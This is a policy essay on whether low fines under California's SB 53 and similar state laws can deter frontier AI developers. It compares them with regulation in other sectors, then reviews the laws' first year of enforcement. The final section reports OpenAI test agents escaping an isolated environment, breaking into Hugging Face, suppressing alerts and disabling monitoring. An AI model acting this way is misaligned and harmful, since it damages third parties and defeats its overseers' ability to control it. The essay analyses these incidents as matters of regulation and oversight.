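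If this is right, the law only has to convince each company that the others will be careful too, rather than force unwilling companies to be careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The table gives an example, with made-up payoffs to one company depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 4 | 0 |
| Company cuts testing | 3 | 2 |

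The company does best when both test fully and worst when it tests but its rival doesn't, so it will test only if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will. An expected penalty of 0.5 for cutting tests lowers the required confidence to 50%. A penalty much smaller than the stakes can therefore lead both companies to test.

But this argument depends on the payoffs. Suppose a company gets 5, instead of 3, by cutting tests while its rival is careful. It then gains by cutting tests whatever its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty of 0.5 is too small to change its choice. Full testing becomes worthwhile only once the penalty reaches 1, which cancels the gain from cutting tests.

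Bores's own example looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that cuts its testing wins customers from one that doesn't. But he also writes that no company wants its models to cause harm, in which case each company would do best if they all tested carefully.

The companies' own statements give mixed evidence. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic indicated in its filing for a stock-market listing that it would accept outside evaluators inside the company even if other companies did not, but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. A player in an assurance game would behave this way. But thezvi also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself. A company that believes this has a strong reason to move first, even if everyone else is being careful.

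Even in an assurance game, a $1 million fine has little effect. If one point in the table stands for $10 million, an expected penalty of $500,000 lowers the required confidence only from 67% to 65%. Most of the reassurance would have to come from the rest of the law. SB 53 helps by making companies publish their frameworks and summaries of their test results, so rivals can read them. But it doesn't make them publish how long they tested, which is what the companies in Bores's example worry about.

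Bores cites New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. The state adopted requirements for financial companies in 2017 and a wider data-security law in 2019. He says that these rules "formalized what responsible companies already do", that the Attorney General has won settlements under them, and that Wall Street has stayed in New York. But the state requires "reasonable" security, a standard a court can apply to every company, whereas the frontier AI laws let each developer write its own framework. A company that follows a weak framework complies with the law and still undercuts its rivals.

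He was also defending an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which had maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. His argument is weaker when applied to the law New York finally passed.

A law can also change behavior by signaling what society expects. Once a safety practice is a legal duty, an engineer who wants more time for tests can tell a manager that skipping them is illegal, and a board has to take a warning from the company's lawyers seriously. Investors and customers may treat a violation as a sign of wider trouble. In the model, these effects increase *L* and can do so even if the fine is trivial.

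Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* describes a similar theory behind SB 53. Once companies disclose their risks, markets, shareholders and public opinion are supposed to punish the careless ones with little help from the state. The essay is skeptical that this will work, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. It also says the $1 million fine may be trivial for these companies.

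The examples don't prove much, because a disclosure rule can reduce a problem without ending it. A better reason for doubt is that outsiders need something to check a disclosure against. An investor can compare a profit forecast with later results, but if a company says it has managed the risk of a catastrophe, the public may have no way to test this until the catastrophe happens.

### Whether California has anything worse in reserve

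In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave another reason to accept small fines. They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a company refuses to cooperate. They pictured the available measures as a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with advice or a warning. Fines come higher up, and at the top is a sanction the company can't absorb, such as losing its license. The regulator rarely uses it, but companies cooperate because they know it can.

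On this view, a $1 million fine could work well as a middle step, as long as regulators can follow it with a much harsher penalty. The EU's system can escalate in this way, from technical discussions up to withdrawing a model from the market.

SB 53 has no such sanction. The act lets the Attorney General seek only a fine for a breach of its safety duties. It creates no license for the state to revoke, and it gives no official the power to delay a release or have a dangerous model withdrawn. It provides for injunctions only in whistleblower cases, where an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an order against the company. The order stays in force during an appeal.

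New York and Illinois set higher maximum fines for repeat violations, but the increase is small. For a company with Anthropic's run rate, the maximum rises from 6.5 minutes of revenue to about 20 minutes.

Any severe sanction would therefore have to come from outside SB 53, which leaves other laws in force. The state could use its general laws against deceptive business practices if a developer lied about its tests, and California has already used other laws in dealing with OpenAI. Victims could sue after an accident. The Legislature could respond to bad behavior with a stricter law.

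These threats are real but poorly suited to the purpose. A victim can sue only after being harmed, while SB 53 is meant to prevent the harm. Deception laws don't help against a company that openly ignores its framework. A new statute takes months or years to pass and would burden the companies that behaved well along with the one that didn't. In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, a company needs to know that refusing to cooperate will make things worse for it in particular.

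### When a fine becomes a price

When the New York bill still had its higher fines, Frazier (2025) argued in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* that a developer would probably treat violations as "a cost of doing business" if $10 million was a small fraction of its revenue. The same fine could be fatal to a smaller developer. Frazier also expected an understaffed Attorney General to pursue the smallest companies, which have fewer lawyers, so that the law would end up protecting the largest ones from competition.

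The final laws largely address Frazier's worry about small companies, since California can fine only developers above its revenue threshold. His worry about large companies has become more serious, because legislators cut the fine for a first violation to a tenth of the amount he had called too low, while the companies' revenues have grown enormously.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, replied that objections like Frazier's would apply to "literally any law". Every fine burdens a small company more than a large one, and every regulator has limited staff. Salib argued that people who worry about catastrophic risks should accept a decent bill when they can get one, since Congress was unlikely to pass anything better soon.

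That is a good argument for passing the RAISE Act, but it doesn't show that the fines will deter anyone. Lawmakers could also set the maximum fine as a percentage of revenue, as the EU does, instead of a fixed amount, so that it weighs about equally on large and small companies.

Frazier's objection assumes that a small fine does too little, but it may also do harm. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) suggests this with an experiment at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late, and a teacher had to stay with their children. The parents' contract didn't mention any consequence for lateness.

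For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. This was under 1% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The other four centers, the control group, had no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

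| Average late arrivals per center per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centers with the fine and stayed high after the fine was removed. It changed little in the control group. The differences between the two groups before the fine were not statistically significant, but the increase under the fine was.

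Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared a harsher penalty, such as the center expelling the child. When the center imposed only a small fine, parents concluded that this was the worst it would do. Coming late was worth more than 10 shekels to them, so they came late more often, and ending the fine didn't make them fear a harsher penalty again.

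The other explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. At first, parents saw the teacher's extra time as a favor they shouldn't abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked, and they still saw it as a service after the price fell to zero. A separate experiment by the same researchers fits this account. They asked people to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and those who got a tiny payment for each correct answer did worse than those who got no such payment. The researchers could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

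The study shows that a small fine can backfire, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and it has clear limits as a guide to AI law. It covered ten small centers in one city, and the offense was minor. Parents knew that the staff would notice every late arrival, but an AI company might hope to hide a violation. Parents also make such decisions alone and face no shareholders, journalists or legislators.

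Still, the first explanation could also apply to frontier AI. Before SB 53, a developer that dropped a safety practice could not be sure how California would react. The act now sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and a company could infer that the state will do nothing worse. That inference would be less safe than it was for the parents, because the act preserves other remedies, but it would become safer if California never used them.

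Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, so their experiment is not an argument against fines in general. They noted that many American day-care centers charge a large fee that rises with the delay. They had not studied this systematically, but their impression was that parents there were rarely late.

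## How low fines have worked in other sectors

Regulators in other industries have relied on low fines for decades, and compliance has ranged from good to very poor. Some statutes cap the fine at a small amount, as SB 53 does, while others allow large fines that regulators have seldom imposed. The amount in the statute has usually mattered less than whether anyone checked for violations and whether firms expected a consequence worse than the fine if they were caught.

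### Pollution and the Harrington paradox

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington made three observations about American pollution control, which Nyborg and Telle (2004) quote in *A dissolving paradox*: inspectors seldom visited most polluters, most states rarely fined the violators they found, and polluters were still "thought to be in compliance a large part of the time". This is odd because, in the standard deterrence model, a firm with so little to fear would pollute.

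The penalties could be tiny. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) gives Harrington's figures for Connecticut, which knew of about 800 violations in an average year and imposed 21 penalties averaging $221, or less than $6 per known violation.

Harrington's own explanation was that a regulator can get more compliance from a small fine by treating firms according to their records. Suppose it costs a factory $15,000 a year to comply, and the largest possible fine is $10,000. If the regulator inspected every year and fined every violation, the factory would keep polluting and pay the fine. But suppose the regulator only warns a factory that passed its last inspection, and fines one that failed. After a warning, the factory can comply for a year, regain its good standing and then violate again without being fined. This costs an average of $7,500 a year, which is less than paying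 $10,000 every year, so the factory complies half the time and never pays a fine.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggested that an agency can also overlook violations in one area in return for compliance in another. With the same numbers, a firm with two plants would rather spend $15,000 to clean up one, if the agency overlooks the other, than pay $20,000 in fines for both.

There is good evidence that escalation matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designates some polluters as high priority violators, which brings more inspections and higher fines until they fix the problem. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) modeled how plants respond and simulated a system without escalation. Pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and the EPA would have to raise fines by 519% to keep damage constant. An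 earlier version (2018) estimated that the designation alone was as burdensome for the average plant as a $10,900 fine every quarter.

These numbers come from a simulation, so they depend on the model being roughly right about how plants would behave. The mechanism also needs regular inspections and a status that firms want to regain. SB 53 has neither, though New York and Illinois have a weak form of escalation in their higher fines for repeat violations.

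A more basic objection is that polluters may never have complied as well as people thought. Heyes warns that agencies usually count a polluter as compliant until they can show otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, estimated that only 3% of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits really were. Another early study, by a White House council, found that 65% of industrial sources violated the limits at some point, but did so only 11% of the time, so most sources could still be in compliance at any given moment.

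Nyborg and Telle looked for the paradox in Norway, where most manufacturers need a pollution permit. The permits limit emissions and require measures such as internal environmental checks. The regulator inspected each firm that had to file annual self-reports about every 27 months on average, and the riskiest ones every 15 months. From 1997 to 2002, inspectors found violations in 79% of inspections and major violations in 12%. The regulator considered prosecution after only about 3% of inspections between 1992 and 2002.

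Prosecution was rare and so were persistent major violations, which looks like Harrington's puzzle. But the regulator normally began with a warning letter, and a firm that ignored it could lose its permit or face prosecution. The maximum sentence was 15 years in prison, and almost every firm the regulator formally accused ended up with a criminal penalty. When an inspection led an officer to recommend closer scrutiny or prosecution, the firm did much better at the next inspection in 76% of cases.

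Nyborg and Telle conclude that there was no paradox. Firms often committed minor violations, which the regulator tolerated, but seldom persisted in serious ones, which it would have punished harshly. Their data cover one country, so they can't rule out the paradox elsewhere, but they also found very little evidence for it in the earlier literature.

More recent American figures don't suggest high compliance either. Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the EPA, puts the rate of serious noncompliance with environmental rules at 25% or more, and 50 to 70% or more for large facilities, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Enforcement Epiphanies and What to Do About Greenhouse Gases*. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, counted 697 facilities in January 2026 that the EPA listed as having high-priority air pollution violations dating back more than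 34 months.

Giles thinks the design of a rule matters more than its enforcement, and that a good rule makes compliance "the path of least resistance". For frontier AI, this would favor duties that are simple to meet and hard to fudge, such as a deadline for publishing test results, over a duty to follow whatever framework the company has written.

### What fines did when regulators used them

The evidence that fines themselves change behavior is better than the paradox suggests. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported their own discharges every month, and inspectors visited about once a year. In an average month, just over 2% of the mills broke their discharge limits, although 99 of the 217 did so at least once in the nine years.

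One additional fine on a mill reduced the violation rate among mills in the same state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because the fine showed them that the regulator was willing to act. Formal orders and notices that didn't involve money had no detectable effect.

If AI companies respond in the same way, California's first successful case could matter a good deal more than the amount of the fine. I would not push this too far, though: -- 

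the mills had to guess how severe their regulator would be, while an AI company already knows the maximum for each violation. Discharge limits are also numbers, so a mill could tell exactly what it had to do to avoid the next fine.

A high maximum fine achieves little if the regulator doesn't use it. *Profiting from Pollution*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, examines the civil cases that the EPA brought under the Clean Air Act against fixed sources such as power plants and refineries. It puts the maximum fine at $101,439 per violation per day, or about $37 million a year. Many violations lasted for years, but the largest penalty in any of these cases was $24 million, including the cost of environmental projects.

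In 36% of the cases, including almost every large violation, the violation was profitable even after the fine. The copper producer ASARCO, for example, paid a $4.5 million penalty and had to spend $9 million on local projects after years of violations at a smelter in Arizona. But it had gained an estimated $32.5 million by delaying about $150 million of work. In every profitable case, the EPA could legally have demanded more. Removing the gains would have required total penalties about five times as large.

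The article covers only firms that the government caught and sued, so it can't show how many firms obey the law. But it does show that a daily maximum, which would make SB 53 look much tougher, can still leave violators better off.

Regulators have reason to hold back from prosecuting firms because prosecution is expensive. In *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2003) show how a regulator with a fixed budget can lose control. In one of their examples, compliance costs each of 1,000 firms $20,000, and every dollar the regulator spends on a case adds two dollars to the penalty. The regulator needs about $10,000 to deter a single violator, but about $10 million if all 1,000 firms violate at once. With less than that, violating is cheaper for every firm. Warnings help by bringing firms back into compliance before the regulator has to spend anything.

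California has only a handful of large frontier developers, so their number is unlikely to overwhelm the state. The cost of each case is a bigger worry, because the leading AI companies can afford lawyers as good as almost any defendant's. Heyes describes models in which a firm can spend money either on complying or on lawyers who reduce its fine. In some of them, a higher fine mostly leads to more spending on lawyers.

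### Workplace safety: inspections and bad press

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began much as the frontier AI laws did. In 1971 it turned a large body of industry consensus standards into binding rules. Its fines were also low, with a federal maximum of $7,000 for a serious violation from the early 1990s until 2016.

Inspections nevertheless made workplaces safer. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't picked. The random choice makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were already becoming safer for some other reason.

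Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces later had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

The experiment tested inspections together with any fines that followed, so it can't show how much the fines contributed. Scholz (1997), an older review of the evidence, reports that safety improved after OSHA imposed penalties, but that larger penalties had little more effect than smaller ones. This fits the idea that a penalty works partly by getting managers to pay attention to a problem. But OSHA's penalties were generally small, so the finding is weak evidence of what a very large one would do.

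Publicity could be more powerful than either. In 2009 OSHA began sending local media and trade publications press releases about violations that led to fines of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined just above $40,000 is probably much like one fined just below it, except that OSHA publicizes only the first. If workplaces near the first then behave differently from those near the second, the press release is the likely cause.

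Johnson found that a press release led other workplaces to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to get the same improvement. The evidence suggests that employers mainly feared how their workers would react, so the effect may be more limited elsewhere. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce it.

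AI companies would find it harder to escape attention. The national press covers them closely, and they depend on researchers who can find work with a rival. A lawsuit by California's Attorney General would be front-page news even if the fine were trivial. But OSHA's press releases worked because inspectors had first visited workplaces and found violations. The inspectors could also check guardrails against a written standard, while someone checking an AI company's framework often has only the company's own wording to go by.

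### Clinical trials: a large fine that nobody imposed

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completing the trial. Sponsors who miss the deadline can face fines of more than $10,000 a day, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results* (2020). A year's delay could cost a sponsor over $3.65 million, more than three times SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation.

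Missing results are very easy to detect, because anyone can check the register on ClinicalTrials.gov. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial that was due to report under the detailed rules that took effect in 2017. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time. About one in three had not reported at all, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020).

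DeVito and colleagues found that compliance was not improving, and thought the likely reason was that regulators weren't enforcing the law. InSight+ also reported that the law wasn't being enforced, more than 12 years after Congress passed it. The study had no comparison group in which regulators imposed fines, so it can't prove that fines would have helped. But it is hard to see what else was missing, since the duty was clear, the violations were public, and the fine was large enough to matter to most universities and hospitals.

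Companies did much better than those universities and hospitals, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to report on time. Drug companies have staff to handle regulatory paperwork. They also need the same regulator to approve their products, which may make them reluctant to annoy it. Frontier developers also have plenty of lawyers and compliance staff, but they don't need California's approval to release a model.

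### Modern slavery statements: publishing without saying much

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 is closer to SB 53, because it requires companies to publish a document about how they deal with a risk. A company that does business in the UK and has a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on what it has done to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains. A director has to sign the statement, and the board has to approve it.

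The act originally set no fine. As Linklaters' *ESG Quick Guide* explains, the government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but Linklaters, a law firm, knows of no case in which it has done so. The act also doesn't prescribe what the statement must contain. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps at all, as another law firm points out in Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?*

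The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* puts persistent noncompliance with the act at 40%. An independent review estimated that more than a third of eligible firms were not complying. According to the review, businesses and campaigners agreed that the main causes were a lack of penalties and enforcement, and confusion about what the law required. The Centre reproduces the review's findings in *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*.

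The statements that companies did publish were often too general to be useful and didn't discuss the risks in the company's own sector or regions. The Resource Centre, which campaigns on these issues, concludes that the act has not significantly improved what companies do about slavery. The statements may be getting worse. In 2024–25, just over half of the businesses that had to publish a statement set goals in it, down from over three-quarters in 2023, according to government data that Osborne Clarke cites.

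SB 53 is stronger, because it prescribes topics, bans false statements and carries fines. It also applies to a few famous companies, and a missing framework from one of them would be noticed at once. I

n the UK, a small supplier could skip its statement and expect nobody to care. Outright failure to publish is therefore less likely under SB 53. Vague statements are the more relevant danger.

A bill the British government introduced in June 2026 would prescribe which topics a statement must cover and allow fines of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fine would be £100 million.

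### The General Motors ignition switch

American carmakers have to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a safety defect within five working days. This duty is much like a frontier developer's duty to report a critical safety incident, since the company usually learns of the problem long before the regulator does.

General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, stalling the car and disabling its airbags. In May 2014, GM agreed to pay a $35 million civil penalty for failing to report the defect in time. *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (Barajas, 2014) reported that the defect affected 2.6 million cars and had been linked to 13 deaths, and that GM admitted it had known about the problem for more than ten years.

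The consent order between NHTSA and GM describes GM's $35 million civil penalty as the maximum for a related series of violations. The penalty was also the highest that any NHTSA recall investigation had produced, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty*. GM's revenue in 2013 was about $155 billion, so it took in $35 million roughly every two hours.

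In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over the defect, almost 26 times the civil penalty. GM's compensation fund paid out about $595 million and accepted claims for 124 deaths, compared with the 13 known in May 2014.

Criminal law and the threat of lawsuits existed throughout the decade in which GM failed to report the switch, but they did not get it to warn the regulator in time. They punished the company after people had died. This weakens the argument that low fines are sufficient and that the system worked because the small fine was only one part of a much larger punishment.

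Large liabilities can even discourage reporting. Heyes gives the example of a tanker captain who, facing a very heavy penalty for an oil spill, may keep quiet and hope nobody traces the oil, which delays the cleanup. The penalty for hiding a spill therefore has to be much higher than the penalty for the spill itself. SB 53 is right to fine a company for failing to report an incident rather than for the incident itself. But a report could lead to lawsuits and lost customers, and a company that thinks it can keep the incident secret may fear these far more than the fine.

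### When low fines went with compliance

| Case | Outside checks | How easy the duty is to check | What violators could expect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian polluters | Inspection every 27 months on average | Fairly easy | A warning, then prosecution | Minor violations common, persistent serious ones rare |
| US paper mills | Inspection about once a year | Easy: monthly limits | An occasional fine | About 2% in violation in an average month |
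| US workplaces | Inspections, some of them random | Fairly easy | Small fines, sometimes bad press | Fewer injuries after inspections and press releases |
| US clinical trials | Public register | Very easy | Nothing in practice | 41% reported on time |
| UK slavery statements | No inspections | Easy for publication, hard for quality | Nothing in practice | 35–40% failed to comply, many statements vague |
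| GM ignition switch | None that found the defect in time | Hard: GM held the evidence | A capped fine, and much more if exposed | Reported about ten years late |

Firms complied reasonably well under low fines where they expected a violation to have consequences and inspectors visited. The comparison is rough, because the sectors differ in many other ways and the researchers measured different things. Still, transparency was not enough by itself in clinical trials, most of which missed the deadline even though everyone could see who was breaking the law.

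Publicity seems to work best when it follows an official finding. Workers learned from OSHA's press releases that an inspector had found serious violations at a particular workplace. A vague slavery statement gives customers and employees nothing as specific to react to.

A larger sanction helps if a firm expects to face it soon after refusing to comply. Norwegian firms got a letter with a deadline and knew what could follow if they missed it. GM risked a much larger punishment later, but only if someone outside the company worked out what was wrong with the switch.

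SB 53 meets these conditions for some duties but not others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and the company would be embarrassed if it hadn't. It is much harder to find out whether the company ran the tests it promised or hid an incident. SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, so California has to rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the companies' own reports. From 2028, the Illinois audits will come closer to an inspection, although each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

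## What the first year of enforcement shows

California has announced no fines under SB 53 in the eleven months since the law took effect. The two disputes that have tested it most both involve OpenAI. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in, but under older laws.

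A law like SB 53 can fail because the fine is too small to deter a company, because no duty covers the dangerous conduct, or because nobody can tell whether the company complied. Raising the fine helps only if the law covers the conduct and the state can find out about it, since otherwise the company pays nothing.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous they could be.

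The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that this rating triggered safeguards OpenAI had not put in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special protections to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said the extra protections are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report clarified what it had intended.

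Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording because it had neither followed its plan nor updated the plan before the release.

Midas also argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy. The company has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. According to Midas, an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

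If a court accepted Midas's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might not be a defense. SB 53 exempts good-faith statements from its ban on misleading claims, but it has no such exemption for failing to follow a framework. Good faith could still reduce the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation. OpenAI also published its clarification in a report on one model, whereas a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI therefore has to argue that the clarification describes what the framework had always meant.

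The case would be difficult for the state too, because it would have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex passed the threshold of 10^26 operations and ask a court to choose between two readings of a document that OpenAI wrote for itself.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced any action over the model since.

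Midas made a simpler accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it said it would rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to the Romanian magazine Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), Midas found no such ratings in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and counted at least three breaches of SB 53 during the year.

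OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer document explains how its practices match what regulators require. But Midas pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance document separate from its main safety policy, and a company with two documents can argue about which one it has to follow. Still, the September accusation would make a better first case for the state than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because a judge can check whether a report contains four risk levels without deciding how autonomous a model is.

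### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

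Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It said the agents had reached five customer datasets and that it had found no effect on other customers' models or data, IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

California said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The table compares the incident with the statute's definition of a critical safety incident.

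| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Reported damage far below the catastrophic level |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported deaths or injuries |
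| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The break-in closely resembles a catastrophic risk as SB 53 describes it, since the models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack on their own. But the risk must also reach the statute's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count, though a fall in a company's share price does not.

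The rule on deception comes closest, because it doesn't require harm. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the state could have argued that OpenAI hadn't designed it to make the models deceive the company. But breaking through a technical barrier isn't obviously deception. The state would also have had to show that the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

A later episode may fit this rule better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Incident reports are confidential, so the public wouldn't know if the company filed one about this.

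SB 53 seems to have left out the break-in more because of its requirement of actual harm than because the break-in happened during testing, before a release. Legislators deliberately added the harm requirement to some categories of incident, as a California Legislature analysis of the bill shows. The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on a release, and the state's reporting form must include whether an incident involved a company's internal use of a model. In August, OpenAI seemed to think the timing was the reason when it asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation, a request that The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes.

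Other parts of SB 53 might still apply. Every framework must address the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. If OpenAI's framework promised secure test environments and the company didn't provide them, the Attorney General could seek a fine, even though the break-in was not reportable.

### California sues under older laws

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the break-in, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

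The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time of the lawsuit, the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, about a third. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and some may have been minor.

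In one incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly got out of its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

Bonta's office says it still doesn't know how large the problem is because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

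OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state, and would continue to cooperate.

OpenAI has a point about being singled out. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar problem. In September, Bonta said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. So far he has sued only OpenAI. That difference in treatment doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

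The lawsuit makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice in the unfair competition claim, but press accounts of the complaint mention no such argument.

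The older laws give the state remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, including by installing monitoring systems and securing its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

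The fines, by contrast, could be tiny. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation, 1/400 of the maximum for a violation of SB 53. But as with SB 53, the total depends far more on how the court counts violations than on the amount per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each company, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion for one defendant.

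This lawsuit gives some support to the view that SB 53's fines are sufficient. Other California laws provide the harsher sanctions that SB 53 lacks, and the state was ready to seek them within four months of OpenAI's announcement. But it acted only after a public break-in, and it still has to convince a court that unsafe testing is a public nuisance. If it loses, AI companies will have much less reason to fear sanctions from California beyond a $1 million fine.

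### Which part of the law failed

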